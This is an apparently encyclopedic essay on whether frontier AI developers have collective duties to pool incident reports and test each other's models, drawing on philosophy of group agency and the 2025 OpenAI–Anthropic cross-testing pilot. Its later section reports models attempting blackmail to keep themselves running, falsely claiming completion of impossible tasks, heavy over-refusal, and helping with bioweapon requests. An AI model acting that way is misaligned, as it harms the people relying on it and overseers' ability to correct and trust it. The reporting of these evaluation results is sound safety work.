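# Collective duties among AI developers: shared safety obligations and consent

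## What it means for a group of firms to have a duty

"AI developers must pool their incident reports" states a collective duty, which is a duty ascribed to several parties together. The parties here are the frontier developers, firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. An incident report describes a model's failure or a harm that followed from one, and pooling the reports means putting them in a shared store that every developer can learn from. The case for pooling starts from how far the risks reach. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), coalitions can usually address AI risks better than individual companies or countries, and even competitors should share information where needed.

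Some AI developers already cooperate. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, have a voluntary arrangement for exchanging information. Developers also work together directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites a pilot exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety evaluations together. It remains an open question whether firms have a duty to cooperate in these ways, to whom they would owe it, and whether it would also apply to a developer that hasn't joined any such arrangement.

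### Three readings of one sentence

The sentence about incident reports can be read in three ways. On the separate reading, each developer has its own duty to hand over its reports. On the industry-body reading, an organisation acting for the industry, such as the Forum, has a duty to run a pool of reports. On the joint reading, the developers hold a duty together, although they do not form a single agent.

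The readings differ on who is at fault when no pool exists. Suppose that, of three developers, A has offered its reports to the others, B has refused, and C has never answered.

On the separate reading, we consider the firms one at a time. A has done what it could. Whether B and C have done wrong depends on what exactly their duty was. A separate duty must be something that one firm can carry out, and no firm can create a pool alone. *The Tripartite Model* (Collins 2019) introduces the duties of groups with a similar example, in which not even the Prime Minister, acting alone, can ensure that Britain gives safe harbour to more refugees. If the duty is only to send reports to the pool where there is one, B and C have not broken it either, because there is no pool, and so no firm has done anything wrong.

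Existing law is closest to the separate reading. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines rules outside the United States and China and finds that existing duties fall mostly on deployers, purchasers, platforms and firms already under supervision. It finds no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold.

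On the industry-body reading, the body has failed, and A, B and C are at fault only so far as they let it down as members. This works well enough for a body that can demand reports. Collins discusses a similar case, in which Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, said that the international community had a duty to stop the bloodshed in Syria. She does not treat this as a claim about the UN itself, because the UN lacks the authority to require its members to bring peace there. A forum with a voluntary arrangement is in much the same position, so it could be at fault for never asking for the reports, but hardly for failing to get them.

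On the joint reading, the three developers, including A, have failed to fulfil a joint duty. A may deserve no blame, but it still shares the unfulfilled duty, so it has reason to keep pressing B and C or to start a smaller pool with one of them. It is disputed whether agents with no shared decision-making procedure can have such a duty. Collins calls the idea a category error and would instead say that each developer has a duty to take steps towards a pool in response to the others.

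### Why a company can have duties

All of these readings assume that a company, which is itself a group of people, can have a duty. The usual defence is that some groups are group agents, organised groups that can form and carry out decisions of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Collective Responsibility* (2005) summarises three marks of such groups that the philosopher Peter French identified in 1984. They have mechanisms for choosing a course of action rationally, they enforce stricter standards of conduct than the wider community does, and they have defined roles through which individuals exercise certain powers. A frontier developer fits this description, unlike a crowd in a railway station.

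*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) sets out Christian List and Philip Pettit's account of agency, on which an agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode its goals, and the capacity to act on those goals in line with the representations. List grants that even a thermostat meets this definition. To be morally responsible, an agent must also be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and act on that judgement, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and have control over what it chooses. A company can be designed to meet these conditions. For example, if a developer has a procedure that lets a safety finding stop a model's release, it can act on a judgement that release would be wrong.

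List has an example from legal theory that counts against the view that the judgement is really that of the directors. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid.

Suppose three judges must find a defendant liable if, and only if, a contract was valid, it prohibited a certain act, and the defendant did that act. Each judge rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so each thinks the defendant is not liable. But two of the three judges accept each condition, so if the court votes on the conditions separately and derives its verdict from the results, it must find him liable. That is the court's verdict, even though no judge agrees with it. The same could happen in a developer's release committee. If a model must pass three tests before release, and three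 members each think it failed just one test, each a different one, voting on the tests separately will release a model that every member would have held back.

Some philosophers deny that groups can be morally responsible. H. D. Lewis wrote in 1948 that only individuals bear moral responsibility, and called collective responsibility barbarous. R. S. Downie argued that collectives make no moral choices and so have no moral faults, and Jan Narveson argued that only individuals can be moral agents. More recently, Matthew Baddorf has argued that moral responsibility requires consciousness, which companies lack. Much of the resistance stems from the fact that a company can act only through people.

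List accepts that a group's actions depend on its members, but denies that this prevents the group itself from acting. A person's actions depend on her visual cortex and her muscles, yet it is the person who acts. List also denies that a group must be responsible for a harm whenever its members' responsibility falls short of it, since morality may leave such gaps. In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the operating company, but nobody was legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. On List's view, the company was responsible only if it met the conditions for responsibility.

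The weak point is whether a group can control what it does. List and Pettit argue that control is no more mysterious in a group than in a person, and *Collective Responsibility* fairly objects that this leaves group control unexplained. The objection seems to be a bigger problem for blaming a company than for expecting something of it. Anyone who sides with Lewis can also restate a developer's duties as duties of its directors and staff, but then we have to ask again who must set up the pool, with more people to consider.

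### Which duties a company can have

Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, argue that group agents can have the same kinds of obligation as individuals, and with the same strength. They consider obligations to keep promises, to avoid causing harm, to help those in need, to repair past wrongs, to give up the benefits of injustice, and to favour those with whom one has a special relationship. For each kind, they ask what an agent must be like to have it and whether anything about being a group prevents this.

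To make a promise, for example, a group first decides to commit through its decision-making procedure, and then someone whose role it is announces the commitment. The group must then last long enough to keep the promise, which seems to be a problem for companies because they merge and split. Collins and Lawford-Smith answer that a company normally carries its decisions and much of its membership forward from year to year, and that a person's identity can also break down, though less often.

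They use two cases to argue that markets, rather than anything special about groups, explain why competitors seem to owe nothing when they benefit from a wrong done to a rival. In the first, vandals wreck a coffee shop, and its customers go to the shop down the road, which seems to owe the wrecked shop nothing. This case alone might suggest that companies are exempt from duties over such benefits. In the second, a thief takes a flower seller's stock, and her rival seems to owe her nothing either, although the rival is an individual.

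A group's duties may seem too demanding if they require it to abandon its main purpose, as when an oil company is asked to give up oil. But people also have projects at the centre of their lives, and companies sometimes change theirs. A second worry is that members are burdened twice, by their own duties and by the group's. Collins and Lawford-Smith reply that neither set of duties always takes priority. For example, a member should put a group duty with very high stakes ahead of a lunch appointment.

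The argument goes case by case, and Collins and Lawford-Smith concede that their pairs of examples about unjust benefits fall short of proof. A more important limit for AI developers is that the argument covers only group agents, so it supports extending a person's duties to OpenAI, but not to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together. Special relationships between the companies will not easily ground such joint duties either, because Collins and Lawford-Smith find it hard to make sense of obligations of this kind between two banks that merely compete.

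### Duty, blame and the reasons to cooperate

A duty concerns what an agent ought to do from now on, while responsibility, in the sense that matters to blame, concerns what it has already done. Collins warns against assuming that the two always go together, since a person who pours poison into a friend's glass, reasonably believing it to be gin, breaks a duty but is not to blame. De Haan (2020), in *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties*, argues that a group that is not an agent can be responsible for a wrong without having violated a collective duty, because its members' breaches of other duties can produce a wrong for which only the group is responsible. Suppose a developer keeps quiet about a failure, the same failure recurs at a rival, and the public blames the AI industry. Even if the public is right, it does not follow that the developers had a joint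 duty to pool their reports.

A correlative duty is a duty that one party has because another party has a right against it, and a promise is the familiar way to create one. If a developer promises a rival the results of tests on the rival's model, the rival has a right to the results and the developer has a correlative duty to hand them over. It is harder to say whether a whole group can have a right to pooled reports that nobody promised it.

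Other arguments for pooling appeal to its benefits. A public good is a benefit that nobody can easily be excluded from and that one person's use does not reduce. For example, a published warning about a flaw common to many models is a public good, since any developer can read it without using it up. A shared store open only to members would not qualify, because it excludes outsiders.

Public goods are prone to a collective action problem, in which each party gains by leaving the effort to others, but all end up worse off than if all had contributed. Suppose there are ten developers, and a firm that publishes its warnings loses 3 units but brings 1 unit of benefit to each of the ten, including itself. Whatever the others do, a firm is 2 units worse off if it publishes than if it doesn't. Yet if all ten publish, each gains 10 − 3 = 7. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes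 safety spending among AI developers in similar terms: one firm's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, but its competitors would bear most of the losses, so every firm is tempted to spend too little. That gives the firms a strong reason to cooperate, but showing that they have a duty to do so takes a further argument, since people often have reason to do things they do not owe to anyone.

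### Two questions of consent

A firm can agree to join a group without agreeing to every duty the group takes on. In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for adopting shared safety standards (quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). In making this promise, they did not agree to any standard that the forum might later adopt. By contrast, two developers that contract to test each other's models take on a specific duty without joining a group.

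The difficult case is a member that joins willingly and then loses a vote. Suppose a forum decides by majority to pool incident reports, and one developer voted against. For Collins, the members of an organised group are those committed, even tacitly, to abide by the results of its decision procedure. In her example, friends at the beach are deciding where to have lunch. One would prefer sushi but joins the discussion that settles on burgers, and even staying silent can count as taking part. By this standard, the outvoted developer is presumed to be committed to the result, though strong reasons can override that presumption. Collins also allows that membership may demand less of those coerced into it. The presumption holds only if the developer committed to the procedure in the first place, and members of a forum where sharing information is voluntary may never have agreed to follow a majority.

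A developer outside every forum has consented in neither way, so any duty it has needs another ground. The capacity to act together might be enough, which the case of bystanders on a train tests. The 2025 agreements to share information and test models show what firms can owe because they said they would do it. The testing breaches of 2026 raise the possibility that developers owe pooled reports because others have a right to them. American nuclear operators began to police one another after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 because they had a joint interest in avoiding another accident. The White House accord and the Paris Call raise the issue of consent, since some developers signed and others did not. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI tests fair play, the principle that those who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe their share of its burdens. European and American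 laws test whether legal authority can ground a duty without the firms' agreement. The 2026 calls to slow development add obstacles that any of these grounds must face, namely rivals who refuse to do their part and competition law that may prevent an agreement.

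## The bystanders on a train and the duties of unorganised groups

If firms can owe something together just because they are able to do it together, a developer could have a duty without having agreed to anything. Philosophers usually discuss this possibility using cases of rescue by strangers, and much of the discussion goes back to Virginia Held's 1970 paper *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* The strangers in her cases are an unorganised group, meaning a set of agents with no shared procedure for making decisions.

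### Held's two cases

In Held's example, seven strangers are sitting apart in a subway car. The second smallest pushes the smallest to the floor and strangles him while the other five watch and do nothing. Within five minutes the victim is dead. Held rules out the usual excuses. None of the five could subdue the attacker alone, but two or more very probably could without serious injury, and there are too few passengers for them to get in each other's way. *What ‘We’?* (Lawford-Smith, 2015) explains that Held also assumes all five would want the attack to stop, and that it hardly matters who holds the attacker's arms and who sits on his legs.

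Held concludes that the five passengers are morally responsible for failing to act as a group. She limits this conclusion to cases where the right action is "obvious to the reasonable person" and its expected outcome is clearly favourable.

In Held's second case, several strangers could free a trapped man if they worked together, but they disagree about how to do it and fail. Because no single course of action was obvious, she does not consider each of them responsible for failing to free him. She suggests that they may all be responsible instead for not forming an organised group, which could have chosen a method, for example by taking a vote, and carried it out.

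Held adds that when an unorganised group is responsible for a failure, every member is responsible too, though perhaps to different degrees. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, objects with a variant of the train case. One passenger calls the police and asks the others for help, but they avoid her eye, and the victim suffers further harm before the police arrive. She has done nothing wrong, yet the group that failed to act includes her, because the others should have acted with her. A developer that offers to pool its incident reports and is refused is in the same position. Schmid argues that if the passengers are jointly aware of what is happening, the whole group has failed, but those who refused are responsible for the failure.

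It can also be unclear who belongs to the group. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, imagines a victim under a girder that any two people could have lifted. Countless pairs of people did not lift it, but we would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly chose not to. He argues that a group deserves blame only if its members see themselves as parts of a unit that can act and this outlook helps explain what they do. Petersson's view is stricter than Held's, though perhaps not by much in her own examples. He cites Stanley Bates's observation that the people in those examples already have an informal way of deciding and discuss what they might do.

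### Duties to organise

Lawford-Smith denies that an unorganised group can have duties. Her main reason is that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. We usually judge whether an agent can do something by asking whether it would succeed if it tried. An individual student can try to protest, but it is hard to say what it would mean for "university students" as a group to try.

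Some statements about what a group should do are shorthand for what each member should do. When a supermarket will stop offering plastic bags only if no customer complains, "the customers should not complain" means that each customer should not. A charity that asks the whole world for money for malaria nets is asking each person, since every donation does some good. "AI developers should publish warnings about shared flaws" likewise applies to each developer, because each warning helps whatever the other firms do. Other efforts are useless unless enough people join in. Lawford-Smith describes three friends who find a broken-down car that will move only if all three push. Two dislike the driver and refuse to help, so the third has no duty to push.

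Held's train is a harder case for Lawford-Smith, because people who respond well to one another can act together reliably without a leader. She replies first that such passengers may be a group agent, with social norms taking the place of a decision procedure. She is more confident in her second reply, that we can say everything we need to by giving each passenger a duty to respond to the others. She would like to see either better people, who coordinate of their own accord, or better groups, which have a framework ready when needed. She thinks better groups are slightly more reliable, because people don't always know which role to take.

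She accepts that she cannot call the victim's suffering avoidable if no agent controlled the outcome. This is hard to accept when any reasonable observer can see how two passengers could have stopped the attack.

Collins reaches a similar conclusion in *The Tripartite Model*, arguing that only one of three kinds of group, the collective, can have duties of its own. A collective is a group agent, whose members share a decision-making procedure that can take moral considerations into account. A coalition has no such procedure, but its members openly share a goal and tend to respond to one another in pursuing it, like sunbathers who all want people on the beach to keep their towels apart. Any other group, such as the people in a pub, is a combination.

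The members of a coalition must share a goal. Two tennis players share the goal of playing but not the goal of winning, because each wants to be the winner. Collins therefore denies that bankers form a coalition, since each may want only their own bank to survive. Competing firms can still form a collective, however, and she allows that companies that fix prices together might be one.

Even when a group is not a collective, each member may have what Collins calls a coordination duty, which is a duty to respond to the others. In a coalition, a member can presume that the others will do their parts, and so do her own. In a combination, she has to work out what is best to do given how the others are likely to act.

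Often the most useful thing that members can do is to form a collective. Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, summarises the five conditions under which, in Collins's earlier work, strangers must take steps towards this:

1. The task is morally pressing.
2. Nobody has a duty to do it or to work towards it, or too many of those who do are neglecting that duty.
3. If the strangers each took steps towards forming a collective that could do the task, that collective would have a duty to do it.
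4. Each of them can take these steps at a reasonable cost.
5. Nobody else will succeed in bringing about a collective with a stronger duty to do it.

When all five conditions hold, each stranger has a duty to take the steps. Once the collective exists, it has a duty to carry out the task, and its members have duties that go with their roles.

The steps may be small, such as Lawford-Smith's examples of nodding in response to a raised eyebrow or adding one's name to an online list of people willing to act. She concedes that such steps may lead nowhere, since willing people can still disagree about aims, roles and leaders. Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, adds that a person can have a duty to help set up a group agent, but not a duty to make sure it does its job, because no single member controls what it decides.

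### Joint duties

Schwenkenbecher agrees with Collins and Lawford-Smith that only agents can have duties, but she does not think this rules out joint duties, which she compares to dancing. When two people dance together, describing only what each of them does leaves something out, but there is no third dancer made up of the two. If they ought to dance, the duty belongs to both of them together. In the same way, Held's passengers had a joint duty to stop the attack, and they could have fulfilled it, so the duty is consistent with the principle that "ought" implies "can".

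In Schwenkenbecher's 2013 paper, each member's part in a joint duty depends on what she can expect of the others. She must contribute until she has reason to believe that the goal has been reached, or that people whose help is necessary will not give it. Before giving up, she must make a reasonable effort to persuade them. This creates a problem, because if three bystanders all announce at once that they will not help, each gives the other two a reason not to help, and nobody has a duty to do anything.

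If each member of an unorganised group promises only "I will if you will", everyone may wait for someone else to begin. Robert Goodin proposes that each add a second promise: "I will if (you will if I will)." Suppose two developers, X and Y, make both promises about testing each other's models. Y's promise to test if X does meets the condition in X's second promise, so X must test. Y must then test too.

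By 2019 Schwenkenbecher doubted that this was enough, because people may be unable to find out what others have promised. She imagines two people in separate rooms, each with a red button. They know that a person trapped under a log will go free if both press, and will probably die if neither does, but they cannot communicate. She expects most people would say that both ought to press. Neither needs a promise from the other, or evidence of what the other will do.

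Her explanation is that they ought to reason as "we". An agent who reasons this way considers everything that she and the others could do together, finds the best option, and does her part in it, whereas an agent who reasons as "I" looks for the best reply to what others will do. Agents have a joint duty when each of them, after conscientiously examining the evidence, has reason to think that an option they can only carry out together is morally best, to include it in her deliberation, and to work out her own part from it. They must also be able to carry it out together without an undue burden, and no more important duty can stand in the way. Even then, other considerations can outweigh the duty.

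### Choosing a testing protocol

An example from game theory, which Schwenkenbecher uses in an abstract form, clarifies the difference between the two ways of reasoning. Suppose two firms must each choose a protocol for testing models, A or B, without knowing what the other will choose. A is the better protocol, but the results are useful to the firms only if both choose the same protocol and can compare them. The table gives Firm 1's gain, then Firm 2's.

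| | Firm 2 chooses A | Firm 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 chooses A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Firm 1's best reply is to match Firm 2's choice. If Firm 2 chooses A, Firm 1 gets 10 from A and 0 from B. If Firm 2 chooses B, Firm 1 gets 4 from B and 0 from A. But Firm 1 doesn't know what Firm 2 will do, and Firm 2 has the same problem. Both firms choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by changing its choice alone. Both choosing B is also a Nash equilibrium, so the firms can't use best-reply reasoning to decide between the two.

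Firm 1 can choose by estimating the probability *p* that Firm 2 will choose A, but this does not guarantee that the firms reach the better outcome. A is worth 10*p* on average and B is worth 4(1 − *p*), so A is better if *p* is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. A firm with no idea what the other will do might put *p* at one half and choose A, which is then worth 5, compared with 2 for B. But if both firms have used B for years, each may think the other is unlikely to switch, put *p* at 10%, and stay with B, which is then worth 3.6, compared with 1 for A. Both firms have then reasoned correctly from their estimates, but they get 4 each when they could have had 10.

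Concern for the other firm doesn't solve the problem. The firms' combined total is 20 if both choose A and 8 if both choose B. But if Firm 2 chooses B, Firm 1 will also choose B if it wants the highest combined total, because choosing A would reduce that total to 0.

If the firms reason as "we", they compare the four pairs of choices. The best pair is both choosing A, so each firm chooses A without having to predict the other's choice. Schwenkenbecher points out that this way of thinking can also explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, which weighing up the chances cannot explain. The ten developers deciding whether to publish warnings were in such a position, since each firm did better by keeping quiet, but they were all worse off if they all did so. Thinking as "we" is riskier in that case, because a firm that publishes alone loses out.

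There is no simple rule for when to think as "we". Schwenkenbecher believes we should do so by default where cooperation is routine, as in helping to lift a pram onto a bus. Citing Sean Aas among others, she adds that we should often do so unless we have reason to expect others to defect. In other cases, we may first need some sign that the others are willing to cooperate. This leaves a lot to judgement, and a reluctant firm could exploit that.

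Firms that think as "we" can also fail to settle on a choice. Suppose each of two firms has developed its own protocol, and if both use the same one, the firm that developed it gets 10 and the other gets 4. The total is 14 either way, so neither protocol is clearly better for the two together. The firms are like the strangers in Held's second case, who agreed that they should free the man but not on how. They need a procedure for deciding, even if it's only a coin toss.

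### Duties of humanity and responsibility for structures

Bill Wringe goes further than Held or Schwenkenbecher and argues that all people on Earth can collectively have a duty to ensure that everyone has enough to live on. Humanity is not an agent, so it seems unable to act on such a duty. Wringe answers that one party can have a duty that another must act on. His example is that children at the theatre ought to be quiet, but their parents must make sure they are. Humanity could likewise have the duty while individuals had to act on it, for instance by organising.

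Schwenkenbecher rejects this argument. She accepts that the parents may have a duty to teach their children to behave, but argues that nobody can have a duty that another person do something. She also thinks that Wringe confuses two different duties, the group's duty to solve the problem and each member's duty to contribute. Petersson and Olle Blomberg likewise object to separating the bearer of a duty from the party it is addressed to. Schwenkenbecher's own view excludes humanity on practical grounds, because billions of scattered people cannot form a common goal and rely on each other to pursue it. Lawford-Smith observes that Schwenkenbecher and Wringe would ask much the same of individuals. But Wringe thinks individuals must organise because humanity already has a duty, while Schwenkenbecher thinks they must do so because of the good that an organised group could do.

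The accounts so far mostly concern people who come across a problem they did not cause. Doan, in *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*, objects that cases like Held's always involve innocent bystanders, a helpless victim, little risk, and a problem that a single joint action would solve. He imagines some friends outside a diner in Manhattan who know that their ordinary way of life adds to serious environmental harm, and that no single action would end it. By Held's condition, they would not be responsible for failing to act, since there is no obvious solution. Doan thinks this excuses them too easily, because people need to hold one another accountable for seeking a solution when there isn't one yet.

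Iris Marion Young's theory of structural injustice fits such people better. She holds that people whose ordinary activities contribute to unjust social structures share a responsibility to change them. Schwenkenbecher notes that Young distinguishes this responsibility from a duty because the responsibility is more concerned with outcomes and leaves people more discretion about what to do.

An example from Lawford-Smith seems to count against shared responsibility for harm. Over a hundred successive days, a hundred people each drop litter into a small lake, and the fish eventually die. Each person has good reason to think that nobody else is littering. Lawford-Smith holds each of them responsible for littering, but denies that they are responsible as a group for killing the fish. AI developers can't plead such ignorance, because they know who their rivals are and that competition tempts all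 of them to spend too little on safety. Young's view therefore supports a shared responsibility to change these incentives, if the resulting risks fall unjustly on the public. But a firm with wide discretion over how to meet that responsibility could fund safety research and still refuse to let anyone else test its models.

### What frontier developers owe on each account

Frontier developers are much better placed to act together than a carriage full of strangers. There are few of them, they have money and expert staff, and they have years instead of minutes to decide. OpenAI and Anthropic have already run safety evaluations together. Schwenkenbecher's practical objection to duties of all humanity therefore doesn't apply to them. What they ought to do is less obvious than it was on the train, where nobody doubted that the strangling should stop. Developers may disagree about which dangers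 are serious and which tests would reveal them.

A limited task avoids most of this disagreement. Suppose two developers could each run their existing safety tests on the other's next model before its release. They know how to do this and don't need a new organisation for it. If the evidence shows that outside testing would catch dangerous flaws, and each firm can protect its trade secrets at a reasonable cost, the firms meet Schwenkenbecher's conditions and have a joint duty to test each other's models. Held's reasoning leads to the same result if a reasonable person would find it obvious that they should do so. Wringe could also accept a joint duty here, without needing to separate the firms that have the duty from those that must act on it.

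On Collins's and Lawford-Smith's accounts, there is no joint duty even in this simple case. Each firm has only a separate duty to respond to the other, for example by offering access to its model and accepting a fair offer in return. If both firms do what they should, the result may be the same as if they had a joint duty. If one refuses, Lawford-Smith's account implies that the other may have done everything it had to do, provided it made a serious offer and tried to persuade its rival. On Schwenkenbecher's account, the two firms have failed together in a joint duty, although perhaps only the one that refused is to blame.

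Setting up a common testing method for every frontier model is a much bigger task, because developers would have to agree on what to test for, how much access to give, and what result should delay a release. They would be like the strangers who could not agree how to free the trapped man, so on Held's view they might be at fault for not organising, but not for failing to test. Schwenkenbecher's account of thinking as "we" covers fairly simple joint actions, and she allows that people who face a more complex task may instead have to form a group that can handle it. She also grants in *Getting Our Act Together* that large and complex problems do not allow the clear-cut conclusions that small rescues do.

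Collins's five conditions determine when each firm would have a duty to help build such an organisation. The first is met if shared testing would prevent serious harm. The second is met if nobody else has a duty to provide it, or if too many of those who do are neglecting it. The third should hold if the developers can set up a competent testing body between them. The fourth is easy to meet at the start, since a rich company loses little by saying publicly that it will take part if its rivals do, though later steps may be more expensive. The fifth would fail if a government were about to create a testing body with a stronger duty to do the work, and the firms would then no longer have this particular duty to organise.

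For Collins, the developers' duties would also depend on whether they share a goal. If each wants only to protect its own models and reputation, they are a combination, like the bankers, and each should act on its best estimate of what the others will do. If they openly share the goal of preventing an AI disaster, whoever's model might cause it, and tend to respond to each other in pursuing it, they are a coalition. Each firm should then presume that the others will do their parts, so firms that had used protocol B for years would have grounds to move to A together. Members of the Frontier Model Forum would be a collective only if they were committed to following its decisions.

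None of these accounts requires a firm to have agreed to anything. Neither a passenger on Held's train nor a developer outside every forum could be excused by never having volunteered. Nor could the developer escape a joint duty by declining to look into whether shared testing works, because Schwenkenbecher bases this duty on what a conscientious agent would conclude from the evidence. But when a task needs an organisation, these accounts support only a duty to help set one up, not a duty to accept whatever testing rules the other firms have already written.

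## The agreements of 2025 to share information and test each other's models

Firms can also take on duties by agreeing to them. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks, and that summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. What these firms owe one another as a result depends on the terms they accepted and on how an agreement creates duties.

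### What the Forum's members share

The six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, they share three kinds of information. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The second is threats from people who try to manipulate a model or access it without permission. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

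The Forum calls the agreement voluntary, which probably means that each member decides, case by case, whether to share what it knows. The announcement refers to "voluntary inter-firm information-sharing", and the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes an agreement that "enables signatories to share information". Both phrases fit this reading better than the alternative, that firms were free not to sign but must share once they have signed. The members have accepted firmer limits on what they do with the information they receive. They may use it only for safety and security, for example to improve their safeguards or to plan for incidents.

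By the time of the update, the members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and the Forum reported that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum had also used the shared information to develop guidance on prompts about biology and cybersecurity that could be used for good or harm. The update contains no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether all six firms contribute or some only read what others send. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already found it unclear how the agreement worked in practice.

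The Forum still had the same six members in June 2026, when its executive director testified to a US House of Representatives committee (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Non-members include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The Forum plans to try sharing information with some non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

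The Frontier Model Forum does not regard any of this as incident reporting. Its issue brief of May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates three activities that people often confuse. Suppose criminals use a jailbreak to get a model's help in breaking into a hospital's computers. Incident response is the developer cutting them off and repairing the safeguard. Incident reporting is the developer notifying a government body, usually because the law requires it. Information sharing is the developer telling other developers how the jailbreak worked, and it also goes on when nothing has yet gone wrong.

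Under these definitions, pooling incident reports would be a form of information sharing. In slides with the same title as the brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) adds that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. It thinks voluntary sharing suits near-misses and other minor events better than legal reporting does, and warns that firms will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties or triggers a legal duty to report. This is plausible, but voluntary sharing also lets a firm keep quiet about a near-miss without breaking any rule.

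### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Both firms have since released much more capable models, so the results matter mainly for what they show about this way of testing.

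Each firm tested the other's models through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the external safeguards on its own models because they would have interfered with the tests. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* explains that GPT-5 was not tested because OpenAI had not yet released it.

OpenAI (2025) published its results in August. In one test, users tried to trick a model into revealing a secret password, and both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. In tests of factual knowledge without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. They therefore made few false statements but were less useful than o3 and o4-mini, which answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

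On a standard set of jailbreaks, the Claude models seemed to do slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. For example, when a user asked how a landlord could hide his prejudice from tenants, Opus 4 instead explained how to choose tenants lawfully, and the grader counted this as a failure.

OpenAI also looked for scheming, which here means acting against instructions or deceiving people about it. It ran 13 scenarios 100 times each. One scenario tested whether a model given an impossible programming task would falsely claim to have completed it. The results varied widely between scenarios, but overall the two firms' models performed almost the same.

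*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's half of the exercise, reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with requests about bioweapons or terrorist attacks. Every model would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if the scenario gave it a strong enough reason and a clear opportunity. OpenAI's o3 wrongly refused requests in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4, but it behaved better than Opus 4, Anthropic's largest model, in most other respects.

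These comparisons are rough because each firm designed its tests with its own models in mind. OpenAI built most of its scheming scenarios to expose weaknesses in its smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic relied on Claude to score many of the results. But the main benefit of such an exercise is that models face unfamiliar tests. OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic tested for behaviour outside OpenAI's usual priorities, such as whether a model would report its user's crimes to the authorities.

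As far as is publicly known, the two firms have not repeated the exercise. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude soon after the tests, claiming that OpenAI had broken a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the withdrawal was unrelated to the tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would like to continue letting OpenAI's safety researchers use Claude.

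In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to agreeing on a second round of tests earlier that year. According to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, the draft agreement would have been legally binding, and each firm would have promised not to keep the other's data. It covered only models already on sale, so neither firm would have checked the other's next model before release.

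Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites reports that the firms abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. He suggests two obstacles. A firm that tests a rival's model could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy of it. And if a firm releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing of a danger, the warning could be used against it in court. The first firm to accept testing takes on a legal risk that firms can avoid by staying out. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing will probably not last unless a rule imposes it on everyone.

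### Joint commitments and exchanges of promises

In the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's influential account, parties who reach an agreement form a joint commitment, which they make together and none of them can cancel alone. Her best-known example, from *Walking Together* (1990), is two people out for a walk together. If one of them draws ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain, whereas two people who just happen to be walking side by side can each speed up or turn off as they please.

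Gilbert contrasts joint commitments with personal decisions. Someone who decides to go swimming tomorrow can change her mind whenever she likes, because she made the decision alone. A joint commitment forms when each party openly expresses readiness to commit with the others, and this is common knowledge among them. They all become committed at once, when the last party has expressed this readiness. They can cancel the commitment only if all of them agree, because they created it together. They can also agree in advance to an exception, such as a clause that lets any firm leave after three months' notice.

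On this account, whichever firm withdrew from the second round of testing broke no joint commitment, since neither had yet signed. The first round did not commit the firms to a second, because they had agreed only to a pilot, which they completed.

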